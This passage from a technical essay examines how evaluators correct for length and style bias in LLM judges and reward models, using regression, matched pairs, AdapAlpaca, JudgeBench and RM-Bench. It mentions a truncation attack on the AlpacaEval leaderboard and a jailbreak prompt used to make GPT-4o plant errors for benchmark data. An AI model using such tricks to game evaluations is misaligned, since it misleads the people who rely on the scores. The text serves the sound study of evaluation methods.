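*Play Favorites* (2025), which measures whether judges favour their own answers, reports a result that looks like world A. The judges' scores rose with length on every dimension of quality, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression also included human scores for the same answers. Length seems to have been correlated with something the human raters valued too, as Hu and colleagues would expect if longer answers carry more information. But the human raters may have liked length for its own sake, in which case adjusting for their scores would hide the judges' bias.

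Whether length is a bias or a sign of quality can also vary within one benchmark. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, a set of labelled answer pairs for testing judges. LLMBar has adversarial subsets, where the worse answer is designed to look attractive, and a "Natural" subset of more ordinary pairs. In one adversarial subset, the longer answer is correct in only 13% of pairs, but the judge chose it far more often. On the Natural subset, length was a legitimate sign of quality. Correcting for length and format recovered the human verdicts on the adversarial pairs, but fitting the correction required the correct labels. Someone with only the judge's verdicts wouldn't know whether the same correction was removing a bias or a real difference in quality.

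Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared a regression finding with the result of changing the texts. They had older and newer versions of three judge models score the same machine learning research proposals, then measured the gap between the two versions' scores for each proposal. For Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, this gap was fairly reliable, with a correlation of 0.81 between repeated measurements. A regression on proposal features, including length, year, subfield and reviewer scores, explained 46% of the variation in the gap. Longer proposals did relatively better with the newer version.

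They then took the 24 proposals with the most unusual gaps and had another model edit each one in two ways. One edit cut the text to a median of 69% of its length while keeping the technical claims and numbers. The other removed hedging and rhetorical emphasis but left the length almost unchanged. Both Gemma versions scored the originals and the edited texts three times each. Shortening changed the size of the gap by +0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.15 to +0.21), and removing the rhetoric changed it by +0.04 (interval −0.06 to +0.15).

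Length therefore helped predict where the two versions would disagree, but changing the length didn't noticeably change the disagreement. An analyst who had subtracted the regression's length effect would probably have removed the effect of some content that longer proposals tend to contain. Zhang and Yang also describe style as a strong predictor, but the features they list for the regression include length and no measure of style. Removing rhetoric is therefore a weaker check on the regression than shortening the text.

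The experiment covers only 24 texts and one pair of judges, and it can't rule out effects smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. Zhang and Yang label it exploratory. It also measures the gap between the two judges' scores, which would stay the same if both Gemma versions marked every shortened proposal down by the same amount. So the result doesn't show that either version ignores length.

### Too few answers of equal length

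A regression can estimate a win rate at equal length only if the data contain comparisons at or near equal length, a condition statisticians call overlap. When a model nearly always writes more than its opponent, the adjusted win rate is an extrapolation and can depend on a handful of verdicts.

For example, suppose a model wins 150 of the 200 questions where it gives the longer answer and 1 of the 5 where it gives the shorter answer. The two-term regression used earlier for models A and B gives it an adjusted win rate of 46%. If it had won one more of those 5 questions, its adjusted win rate would be 59%, while its raw win rate would rise by half a percentage point.

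Even with many verdicts, regression adjustment can give the wrong answer if it assumes the wrong shape for the curve relating length to the log-odds of winning. For example, suppose a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, by either one or two standard deviations, and its log-odds of winning are 0.90 at one and 1.10 at two. A straight line through these points gives 0.70 at equal length, a win rate of 67%. AlpacaEval's tanh curve, which flattens out as the length gap grows, also passes through both points but gives 0.15 at equal length, a win rate of 54%. Both curves fit the data perfectly, so the data can't show which estimate is right.

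On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, Falcon-7B-Instruct had an average answer length of 478, compared with 2,049 for the GPT-4 Turbo baseline. Adjusting for length raised its win rate from 2.1% to 4.0%, but the adjusted figure is a prediction for answers more than four times as long as its average answer.

The truncation attack that Dubois and colleagues tried works by removing the overlap in quality between truncated and intact answers. GPT-4's weak answers were all cut short and its intact answers were nearly all strong, so the regression had hardly any poor answers of normal length to fit. Regularising the slope is a sensible default for a leaderboard that people try to game, but it doesn't add the missing comparisons.

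Zhang and Yang were trying to convert an old judge's scores into a new judge's, not adjust for style, but they too fitted a slope in a narrow range and then used it outside that range. They fitted a line to 24 proposals from a reference set that Gemma 3 had scored only between 6 and 8. On other proposals, the correction increased the average gap between the two versions from 0.055 to 0.743 standard deviations.

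Arena deals with poor overlap by pooling votes across models. If one model always writes long answers, the effect of length can still be estimated from votes on other models, provided that length matters equally for all of them. AlpacaEval fits a separate slope for each model, so it can't pool in this way. Its users could instead count how many of a model's 805 answers are close to the baseline's length, and treat the adjusted score as a guess when the number is small. Dubois and colleagues object to the length-balanced win rate partly because it becomes unstable when one group has few answers, but that instability is also a useful warning that a single adjusted percentage can hide. A confidence interval around the adjusted score helps because it widens with distance from the data, but like the score itself, it depends on the curve having the right shape.

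### One slope for different tasks

Arena's pooling fails if length matters more for some tasks than for others. For example, voters might ignore length when they compare code but reward it when they compare essays, so that one extra unit of length adds nothing to the log-odds of winning on code and 0.8 on essays. A regression over both kinds of prompt might estimate a common slope of 0.4. If a model is exactly as good as its rivals at both tasks, but writes one unit more than they do on code and matches their length on essays, it wins half its battles on each task. The regression predicts that it will win more than half on code because of its length, so fitting the actual results lowers its estimated strength to −0.2. The model loses about 35 points on the Arena scale, even though its extra length won it no votes.

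Arena's choice to show unadjusted search scores by default, and the strong effect of style on captioning in *VisionArena*, suggest that the effect of style differs between tasks. AlpacaEval fits one slope per model across all tasks, so the same slope applies to a model's coding answers and its travel advice.

The correction a judge needs may also depend on how good the answer is. In Zhang and Yang's comparison, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.11 standard deviations on average. It was stricter by 0.80 on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and by 0.43 on the top third. Correcting every score by 0.11 would remove little of the gap on the weakest proposals and widen it on the others. A linear conversion from old scores to new ones, fitted to all the proposals, accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the gap.

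An analyst can let the slope differ by task, or add terms that let length matter more in some kinds of answer than in others. Comparing the regression's predictions with actual win rates in several bands of length will show whether a straight line or a tanh curve fits. Each added coefficient requires more data. Fitting four style features separately in ten categories takes 40 coefficients, and those for the categories with the fewest votes will be the least reliable. With 805 verdicts per model, AlpacaEval can support few extra coefficients unless it shares slopes between models.

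### Style measured with error

Even a regression with the right features and the right curve removes too little of style's effect when the measure of style is poor. Suppose each unit of style adds 1.0 to the log-odds of winning, and model A averages 0.5 units more than model B. Style then adds 0.5 to A's log-odds. The analyst's measure of style has a reliability of 0.6, meaning 60% of its variation reflects real differences and the rest is noise.

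Noise in the style measure flattens the estimated slope, because some answers that score high on the measure don't have more style. To a linear approximation, the slope falls from 1.0 to 0.6. The adjustment then removes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and leaves 0.2 in A's estimated strength. In an otherwise even contest, this raises A's win rate from 50% to 55%.

Psychologists often run into this problem when they claim that one trait predicts an outcome even after controlling for another. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that when researchers measure the control variable imperfectly, the regression attributes some of its effect to the trait of interest. In the paper's simulations, the false positive rate was highest in large samples, approaching 100% in some cases. More data narrows the confidence interval without shrinking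 the leftover 0.2, so a leaderboard with hundreds of thousands of votes could report that error as a very precise estimate.

If voters and judges react to how wordy an answer feels, its token count is only a proxy, even though a computer can count tokens exactly. A dense technical answer and a rambling one can have the same count. Markdown counts have a similar weakness. If an answer sets its headings in capital letters instead of markdown, readers still see headings, but the header count used in the regression is zero.

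Tone is harder to measure, and some of the labels LMArena got from Gemini must be wrong. Noise in the labels may have shrunk the tone coefficients, which would partly explain why they are so small. The errors may also not be random. If the classifier tends to label a competent answer "positive" because it solved the user's problem, then the tone variable partly measures quality, and adjusting for tone removes some of the effect of quality too.

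If the errors are random, the analyst can correct the slope fairly well by having people or a second classifier relabel a sample, estimating the reliability from the agreement, and dividing the slope by that estimate. In the example, dividing the slope of 0.6 by the reliability of 0.6 restores the slope of 1.0. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error together with the effects. Both methods depend on an accurate reliability estimate. An analyst who assumed a reliability of 0.8 would get a slope of 0.75, remove 0.375 and leave 0.125.

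### Features missing from the list

Regression can't remove the effect of a feature that nobody recorded. It assigns some of that effect to recorded features that correlate with the missing one, as it did to lists when LMSYS left out length, and the rest to the models' strengths. Suppose a warm tone adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning, and one model is always warm while its rivals never are. A regression on length and markdown will add all 0.3, or about 52 Arena points, to that model's estimated strength. Controlling for length doesn't reduce this error if warm and cold answers are equally long on average.

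Controlling for more style features closes some gaps, but each added feature raises the two-worlds problem again. Tone and emojis were added after length and markdown, and an analyst could go on to add confidence, flattery, jargon or the number of examples. LMArena warned that positive tone may go along with the quality of an answer, and the same is surely true of confidence and examples. For instance, a model may sound more confident when its answer is correct.

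A long enough list of style controls would remove much of what the evaluation was meant to measure. Chen and colleagues built simple classifiers that use only the surface form of two answers, not their meaning. The classifiers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of answer comparisons. Some of that success must reflect voters' taste for style, but good answers also tend to look different from bad ones. Adjusting for everything the classifiers can detect would remove both the effect of style and the differences in quality that show in surface form.

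No statistical test can show that a list of features is complete, but an analyst can state how strong a missing feature would have to be to change a result. If model A leads model B by 0.1 in log-odds after adjustment, a missing feature that adds 0.3 to the log-odds per unit would cancel the lead if A's answers had a third of a unit more of it than B's. A reader who has seen both models' answers can often judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

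### Length as a step between model and verdict

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator and aim to estimate a controlled direct effect, an idea they take from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele's *Controlled Direct and Mediated Effects* (2010). A regression can recover such an effect only if the analyst accounts for any common causes of the model and the verdict, and any common causes of length and the verdict.

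AlpacaEval meets the first condition by design, since every model answers the same 805 instructions. The second condition is much harder to meet, because a model's competence in the subject affects both how long its answer is and whether it wins.

In the two-worlds example, the adjusted figure could be right for answers of equal length, but in this example it is wrong even for those. Models A and B each answer half of a set of questions correctly, independently of each other. A always writes 300 words. B writes 300 words when its answer is correct and 100 when it is wrong. The judge ignores length, picks the correct answer if only one is correct, and otherwise chooses at random. The models are equally good, and each wins 50% of the time.

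A and B give equally long answers only when B knows the answer. In those cases A is right half the time, and the judge tosses a coin when both are right, so A wins 25% of the time. When B doesn't know, A's answer is longer and A wins 75% of the time. A regression therefore finds a large effect of length and gives A an adjusted win rate of 25%. But trimming A's answers to B's length without changing their correctness would leave A's win rate at 50%. The judge had no bias, so the raw score was right and the adjustment understated A's performance.

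*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) calls a variable a "bad control" if including it in a regression adds bias. A mediator such as answer length is a bad control when the goal is to estimate the total effect of choosing one model over another, including the effect of its stylistic habits. A company choosing a chatbot may want this total effect, because its customers will read the answers at the length the model writes them. The raw win rate is then a better measure than the adjusted one, provided the judge reacts to length as the customers would.

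To estimate a direct effect, a regression can legitimately control for length, but it must also control for whatever causes both length and winning. In the example, regression gets the effect of length wrong only because nobody recorded whether B knew the answer. With a correctness label for each response, it would find that length had no effect of its own. AlpacaEval's instruction term partly controls for knowledge, because it can pick up the instructions the baseline didn't know how to answer. But it can't capture which instructions the evaluated model knew how to answer, and that knowledge may determine how long the model's answers are.

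### Judges with little bias to remove

Judges newer than AlpacaEval's GPT-4 Turbo may be less influenced by length. *Reliability without Validity* makes the strongest claim to this effect. It tested 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, showing each pair in both orders. It measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found values from 0.0004 to 0.0103. It concludes that people testing judges with standard pairwise instructions no longer need to emphasize verbosity bias.

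That correlation mixes the judge's reaction to length with everything else that goes along with length in MT-Bench, so it doesn't measure the effect of padding an answer. A correlation of zero could come from a judge that ignores length, or from one that rewards length in a data set where the longer answers are slightly worse. In the terms of the earlier table, a bias of +0.4 and a content effect of −0.4 add up to a slope of zero, so a regression would subtract nothing and leave the whole bias in place. The audit also turned off the judges' built-in reasoning, or cut it to a minimum where possible, so its results may not apply to how people normally use those models.

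The correlations are also surprisingly small. If length and verdict were unrelated, chance would make a correlation over 2,391 pairs vary by about 0.02 around zero. All 21 values are within about 0.01 of zero, although they aren't independent, because the judges saw the same pairs. The judges also agreed with the human votes on 79% to 85% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and Chen and colleagues could predict 67.4% of those votes from surface form. A judge that agrees so often with the voters should share some of their association with surface form, even if it has no bias of its own. The correlations with length could still be small if that association involves formatting and punctuation more than length, or if combining the two orders cancelled part of the correlation. The cancellation would happen if a calculation recorded the verdict by position but kept the length difference in its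 original order, though that is conjecture.

Chen and colleagues accept the audit's figure and also point to a data set on which a length-only rule reproduces the labels better than the judge does. They argue that both findings can hold, because the second describes the labels and not the judge. If one kind of system wrote the good answers in a data set and another kind wrote the bad ones, length may predict the label. A length effect estimated from such labels will be large, whatever the judge's own preferences are.

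If a judge ignores length and longer answers are no better, adjustment does little harm, because the slope is close to zero and the score hardly changes. In *Play Favorites*, for example, adding a separate length term for each judge left the estimates of self-favouritism virtually unchanged, because the human scores in the regression had already accounted for length.

Regression adjustment still reduces precision, and the loss grows with the difference between the models' styles. With a linear length term, the standard error of a model's strength at equal length is about √(1 + g²) times the unadjusted one, where g is the average length gap in standard deviations. For a model whose answers average two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the factor is 2.2. With 805 evenly split verdicts, this increases the margin of error from 3.5 percentage points to nearly 8.

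If the judge is unbiased but longer answers are better, as in world A, the adjustment does more damage. The regression subtracts a large slope, so the model loses credit for content that the judge was right to reward. A large slope is therefore not evidence that the judge needs correcting, and an adjustment may become less appropriate as judges improve, even though the slope stays the same.

Tests of the judge itself can also make an unbiased judge look biased. *JudgeSense* (2026) built its test set from human preferences in which the longer answer won about 70% of usable comparisons, and discarded some pairs so that the longer and shorter answers each won half the time. In an early version, the pairs won by longer answers and those won by shorter answers differed greatly in difficulty. Human votes were unanimous on 16% of the pairs in one group and 54% in the other. A judge that was good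 at close calls would have scored higher on one group and so appeared to prefer longer answers. An analyst who based a length correction on that difference would have been adjusting for the judge's skill.

When nobody has measured a judge's bias, an analyst can shrink the correction towards zero. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* includes an adjustable setting for this and reports that it reduces the harm to unfamiliar judges without eliminating it. In the two-worlds example, halving the correction gives a win rate of 59.8%, which is about four points too low in world A and five too high in world B.

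## Matching by selecting similar responses

Regression adjustment requires an estimate of how strongly length affects verdicts. Evaluators do not need this estimate if they show the judge only pairs of answers that are about equally long. Length then has little effect on the verdict, even if the judge strongly prefers long answers.

To compare models A and B by matching, evaluators collect answers from both to the same prompts, often several per prompt to give more pairs to choose from. They choose the feature to match on and the largest difference they will allow (the tolerance). They should do this before seeing any verdicts, because someone who sets the tolerance afterwards can keep changing it until the model they prefer wins. They then discard the pairs outside the tolerance and give the judge the closest remaining pair for each prompt. A's win rate is the share of these pairs in which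 the judge prefers its answer.

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) selected pairs this way to test judges. They started from RewardBench 2, a public set of prompts with labelled good and bad answers, and kept only pairs that differed by at most 20 words and at most 25% in length. From those, they chose pairs to minimise the difference in words and characters. Their main test has 102 pairs, 17 from each of six categories, with a median difference of 6.5 words.

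Both limits are needed because each is too loose for some answers. A 20-word limit is too loose for short answers, since 20 words is half of a 40-word answer. A 25% limit allows an 800-word answer to be paired with a 1,000-word one, and the extra 200 words could contain another argument.

### Less dependence on the shape of the curve

Ho, Imai, King and Stuart (2007) argue in *Matching as Nonparametric Preprocessing for Reducing Model Dependence in Parametric Causal Inference* that matching makes results depend less on the form of the regression. In the previous section, a straight line and a tanh curve that fitted the same verdicts gave win rates of 67% and 54%, because every answer was at least one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. For a pair that differs in length by a tenth of a standard deviation, the line would subtract 0.02 from the log-odds and the curve 0.10, so choosing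 the wrong one would change the win rate by about two percentage points instead of 13.

In that example, however, no pair would fall within a tenth of a standard deviation, so the evaluators would get no estimate from selection. That is better than a precise-looking estimate that depends on an arbitrary choice of curve.

Selecting similar responses doesn't solve the problem of common causes. In the earlier example, where model B wrote less only when it didn't know the answer, regression gave its equally good rival a win rate of 25% instead of 50%. Keeping only the equal-length pairs also gives 25%, because those are exactly the questions B could answer. Selection avoids having to choose a curve, but the choice of curve didn't cause the error in this example.

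### Which prompts and answers survive

Prompts on which two models write answers of similar length may differ from the rest. In an invented example, evaluators have 1,000 prompts and keep only the pairs of answers whose lengths differ by no more than 20 words. Few explanations match because model A writes much longer ones than model B, but most factual answers match because both models state facts in a line or two.

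| Type of prompt | All prompts | Matched pairs | A's win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation or advice | 800 | 40 | 60% |
| Short fact | 200 | 160 | 40% |

A wins 24 of the matched explanations and 64 of the matched facts, which is 88 of 200, or 44%. Weighting the two types by their share of the original prompts gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. The judge has no bias in this example. A falls behind only because facts make up four-fifths of the matched pairs but one-fifth of the original prompts.

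Evaluators can reweight the results this way if they record the types, but the estimate becomes less precise. Most of the weight falls on 40 pairs, so the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with 7 for an ordinary win rate from 200 pairs. Reweighting also assumes that the 40 matched explanations resemble the other 760. They may not, for example if users asked for a fixed number of words in most of the 40.

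The mix of surviving prompts also matters when testing judges. In a larger test, Usami and colleagues applied the same length limits to prompts they hadn't used before and kept 485, including 159 on factuality but only 41 on maths and 25 in a category for questions with several good answers. They warn that this isn't a balanced sample. A version of Qwen3.5-35B with neutral instructions agreed with the labels in 86% of its verdicts overall, but in only 59% on prompts that test precise instruction following, compared with 91% on all the others. If half of someone's prompts tested instruction following, the expected agreement would be about 75%, not 86%.

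Collecting more answers per prompt keeps some prompts that would otherwise be dropped for lack of a match, but it changes which answers represent each model. If model A usually writes about 400 words and model B about 200, the matched pairs will contain A's shortest answers and B's longest. A's shortest answers could be the ones that leave part of the question unanswered. The result would compare answers that few users would see from either model.

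Matching on several features at once leaves few pairs. If 30% of pairs match on each of four features (length, headers, lists and bold text) and the features are independent, only 0.8% match on all four, or 8 pairs out of 1,000. Real style features tend to be correlated, so more pairs would match, but evaluators usually have to choose a few features and leave the others unmatched.

Length matching also removes any credit a model deserves for being brief. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models answer questions about computer science papers, using AI judges to score each answer for correctness, completeness and conciseness. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 were almost level on a combined score for correctness and completeness, at 56.9% and 56.3%. DeepSeek's answers were more concise, and when the score also took conciseness into account, the results were 32.0% and 23.3%.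 Comparing only equally long answers from the two models would hide much of that difference, which is a mistake if readers want short answers.

### AdapAlpaca

Hu and colleagues designed AdapAlpaca to match response lengths without discarding any prompts. They had GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's baseline model, answer all 805 instructions once in each of five length ranges (0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words). For each instruction, AdapAlpaca compares the tested model's response with the reference answer from the same range, so a 450-word response is compared with the 400–600-word answer. The score is the raw win rate over these comparisons.

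The bands match length only coarsely. In the top band, one answer can be at most 25% longer than the other, but in the bottom band a 20-word answer can be paired with a 190-word one. References in the bottom band average 146 words, so a model that writes very short answers is still at a length disadvantage.

The rationale for matching on length comes from Hu and colleagues, who split quality into desirability and information mass. They define desirability as the probability that a judge will accept an answer, and measure information mass by the answer's conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text can't be predicted from the instruction. They assume quality is proportional to the sum of the two. If length affects verdicts mainly through information mass, comparing answers within the same length band holds most of that effect constant.

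Their data support part of this. From the shortest band of references to the longest, average length grew about sixfold and average information mass rose from 0.51 to 0.63. When they asked GPT-4 for biased, inconsistent or illogical answers with about the same information mass as its ordinary ones, those answers' win rate fell far below 50%. But desirability is supposed to be independent of length, and the longest references won 67% of comparisons against AlpacaEval's original answers, while the next longest won 71%. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers lose desirability, for instance by becoming less consistent, which would mean that length affects both parts of quality.

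### Checking length control against matched comparisons

Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to check AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. GPT-4 answered the 805 instructions under three prompts: one for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and a "quality enhancement" prompt for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The team recruited 25 professionals and researchers who knew language models and assigned five to each comparison. The table gives the win rates in percent.

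| Measure | Concise | Detailed | Quality-enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled rate (AI judge) | 35.16 | 54.13 | 49.37 |
| Human rate, original reference | 10.81 | 61.61 | 66.70 |
| Human rate, length-matched reference | 29.56 | 56.02 | 58.88 |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled rates with the human rates against the original reference. They find differences of +24.4, −7.5 and −17.3 points and conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. However, the humans voted on answers of unequal length, so their votes include any preference they had about length. A length-controlled rate is a prediction for answers of equal length, so it should differ from the human rate.

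The human win rates against length-matched references are closer to the quantity that length control estimates, because both answers in each pair come from the same length band. Measured against these rates, the errors shrink to +5.6, −1.9 and −9.5 points, though the last is still large. The judge did not cause that error, because GPT-4's raw win rates against the matched references were within 1.2 points of the human ones. More likely, the regression treated some of the useful content in the quality-enhanced answers as an effect of their length.

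Even this comparison is imperfect, because matching changed more than the reference answer's length. From the shortest band to the longest, the new references had length-controlled win rates of 43.8%, 47.4%, 51.0%, 54.3% and 36.2% against the originals. A concise answer was therefore compared with a somewhat weaker reference than the original. If every concise answer had been in the shortest band, adding the log-odds would turn the 29.6% win rate against that band's references into about 25% against the originals at equal length, and raise the error from +5.6 to +10.5. This calculation is rough because it mixes human and AI verdicts and relies on the length-controlled rates being tested.

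The two methods also evaluate answers at different lengths. AdapAlpaca compares a short answer with a short reference, while AlpacaEval's adjustment predicts the result for an answer as long as the original references, which averaged 364 words.

For other models' concise answers, length control did much worse. Its rate was 18.5 points above the length-matched human rate for Llama 3 70B and 22.5 points above it for Qwen1.5 72B. Human verdicts on these answers barely changed with a length-matched reference: Llama's win rate went from 5.7% to 7.2% and Qwen's from 9.2% to 8.6%. Voters may have objected to something other than brevity, while the regression attributed the losses to length. The regression also had to extrapolate, because a model told to be concise rarely writes as much as the original reference. Another possible explanation is the coarse bottom band, since these answers may still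 have been far shorter than their matched references.

The study also contains a hint that GPT-4's preference for length was no stronger than people's. Against the original references, the raw win rates from GPT-4's judgments were 16.0%, 65.8% and 70.2%, each higher than the human rate, including the one for concise answers. A judge that favored length too much should have rated concise answers lower than people did.

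AdapAlpaca can also separate a model's improvement from its increased wordiness. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and tends to make it write more. It lengthened the average answer of the smallest Tülu 2 model from 204 to 283 words. The model's win rate rose from 3.6% to 8.3% on AlpacaEval and from 5.8% to 9.0% on AdapAlpaca, so about two-thirds of the gain in percentage points remained after matching. Only about half remained in log-odds (0.47 of 0.89), which are a better scale at such low win rates. For the largest Tülu 2 model, two-thirds of the gain in log-odds remained. Some of the difference may again be due to the changed references.

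### Small differences that all point the same way

A tight tolerance limits the size of the remaining difference, but not its direction. Suppose each standard deviation of length adds 0.8 to the log-odds of winning, and evaluators keep pairs within a quarter of a standard deviation. If A's answer is longer in nearly all of them, by 0.15 standard deviations on average, A still gains 0.12 in log-odds, which raises a 50% win rate to 53%. If A's answer is longer in half of the pairs and shorter by the same amount in the other half, the effects nearly cancel. Evaluators should therefore report the average difference with its sign, as well as the largest difference.

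A small controlled test by Usami and colleagues shows the problem. For each of ten tasks, they wrote answers that met progressively more of five requirements, so the better answer in a pair met every requirement the worse one did and at least one more. The longer answer was at most 1.073 times as long as the shorter. But they didn't keep the direction of the length difference independent of quality. When the better answer met five more requirements, it was four words shorter in all ten tasks. All three judges they tested were right every time on those pairs, but a judge that always picked the shorter answer would have been too.

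A four-word difference in length probably had little influence on these judges, since they had five missing requirements to notice. The researchers intended this part of the study only to check that the judges could detect a known difference in quality, but the verdicts alone can't rule out a preference for shorter answers, however tight the cap. The test could have ruled this out if the better answer had been four words longer in half the tasks.

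The same study included 60 pairs in which both answers met the same requirements and differed in length by at most five words. Qwen2.5-14B preferred the same answer in both orders in 27 of them, so something in the wording other than length must have affected its choice. Llama-3.1-8B chose a winner every time, but in 58 pairs it picked whichever answer was in a particular position, a bias that matching on length does not remove.

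### Taking both answers from one model

Test makers can take both answers from the same model instead of matching on features one at a time. The answers should then be similar in tone, formatting and length. *JudgeBench* does this with difficult questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program checked the answers against a known solution or ran the code. The researchers dropped questions on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong. For the remaining questions, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which produced 350 pairs.

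The researchers also removed a style cue that the checking program had created. The program had marked some correct answers as wrong because of small formatting errors, so a judge could have matched the label by spotting the errors. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the solutions regardless of format, and the researchers discarded every answer on which it disagreed with the program.

In this design, the same model writes both the good and the bad answers, so they don't differ in house style as answers from two companies' models would, and a judge can't gain by favouring its own writing. Because a program checks the labels, human voters' taste for long or well-formatted answers doesn't affect them.

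The procedure does not remove differences in style that depend on how well a single model is doing. GPT-4o might write more when it is stuck and tries several approaches, hedge more when it is unsure, or format a solution more neatly when the steps work out. Any of these habits could correlate with correctness, and the procedure does not match the two answers on length.

This method also changes which questions are included, because it keeps only those that GPT-4o gets right some of the time. The researchers repeated the procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer and got 270 pairs. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 64.3% accurate on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% accurate on its own. (Conflicting verdicts in the two orders count as errors, so a score below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.) GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's. A *JudgeBench* score therefore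 partly measures how much the judge's weaknesses overlap with the writer's. Judges have improved greatly since those tests, and *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists scores as high as 93.5 (Kimi-K3), but stronger judges are still tested on the same mixture of questions.

Pairs are also easier to alter afterwards when one model wrote both responses and the label has been checked. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* that people's votes between answers from different models already reflect differences in style. Rewriting those answers can make the label wrong, because the voters never saw the new text. A correct solution to a *JudgeBench* problem stays correct after a careful change of style, so Li and colleagues treat such pairs as suitable for controlled changes to style and length.

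## Matching by rewriting responses

Selection can use only the answers that models have written, so if a model never gives a short explanation, selection cannot find one at any tolerance. Rewriting creates the missing answer by changing one feature of an existing one. The resulting counterfactual pairs can distinguish the two worlds described earlier, in which a judge that rewards content and one that rewards padding give the same verdicts.

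An editor can plant an error without changing the style, to test whether a judge detects it, or change only the style, to test whether presentation affects the judge's score. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of both edits. A reward model scored a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, so the longer wrong answer scored higher than the correct one.

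### Right and wrong answers in three styles

Liu and colleagues' RM-Bench has about 1,300 questions on chat, safety, maths and code, each with a correct and a wrong answer. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, then inserted factual errors into it when given a jailbreak prompt. Human annotators checked both versions. For maths and code, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and automatic checks selected one right answer and one wrong one, much as in *JudgeBench*. For safety, the correct response is sometimes a refusal, and the harmful answers come from an uncensored model.

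GPT-4o's answers were detailed and full of markdown by default. The researchers had it strip out the markdown to make a plain version, then summarise the plain version to make a concise one. Every question therefore has three correct and three wrong answers, which make nine comparisons:

| Correct answer | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
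| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed with markdown | easy | easy | normal |

Each cell of the full table holds the share of questions on which the reward model scores the correct answer higher, so guessing gives 50% in every cell. The normal average covers the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. In the easy comparisons the correct answer has the richer style, and in the hard ones the wrong answer does.

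### What the RM-Bench scores measure

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and most did no better than guessing on the hard comparisons. The model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard comparisons, it scored 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code.

The two equations from the first section's example can separate the effect of correctness from that of style. Let m be the advantage of being correct and s the advantage of the richer style, both in log-odds. Easy accuracy gives m + s = 2.09 and hard accuracy gives m − s = −0.14, so m is 0.98 and s is 1.11, which means the richer style counted slightly more than correctness. These figures are rough because they pool questions of very different difficulty.

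*Patterning in Practice* (2026), which tests a method for debiasing reward models, reproduces scores for newer models and adds its own. The last two columns of this table show the same calculation for a selection from both papers.

| Reward model | Source | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness (m) | Style (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu and colleagues | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
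| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Liu and colleagues | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 | −0.26 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | *Patterning in Practice* | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | *Patterning in Practice* | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | *Patterning in Practice* | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.64 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before debiasing | *Patterning in Practice* | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
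| Gemma 2 9B, after debiasing | *Patterning in Practice* | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Hard accuracy rose from 42.1% for the older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model to 70.1% for the newer 8-billion-parameter one. Measured in log-odds, about two-thirds of the gain came from a stronger response to correctness and one-third from a weaker response to style. Debiasing Gemma instead cut the advantage of style by more than a third and left the advantage of correctness almost unchanged, so hard accuracy rose by 10 points while easy accuracy fell by almost 6.

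SOLAR's results show why hard accuracy alone is a poor measure of resistance to style. Its hard accuracy of 69.4% is close to the best in the table, but its accuracy on easy comparisons was lower. It favored plainer answers, which helps whenever the wrong answer has the richer style. A reward model that ignored style would have similar accuracy on easy and hard comparisons.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable. InternLM2-20B-Reward has a hard accuracy of 50.7% in the 2024 preprint of *RM-BENCH* but 62.8% in the table that *Patterning in Practice* reproduces. The comparison of old and new Skywork models above therefore uses only the later table. RM-Bench is still in use. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, uses it alongside RewardBench, an older test of reward models that rarely detects style bias.

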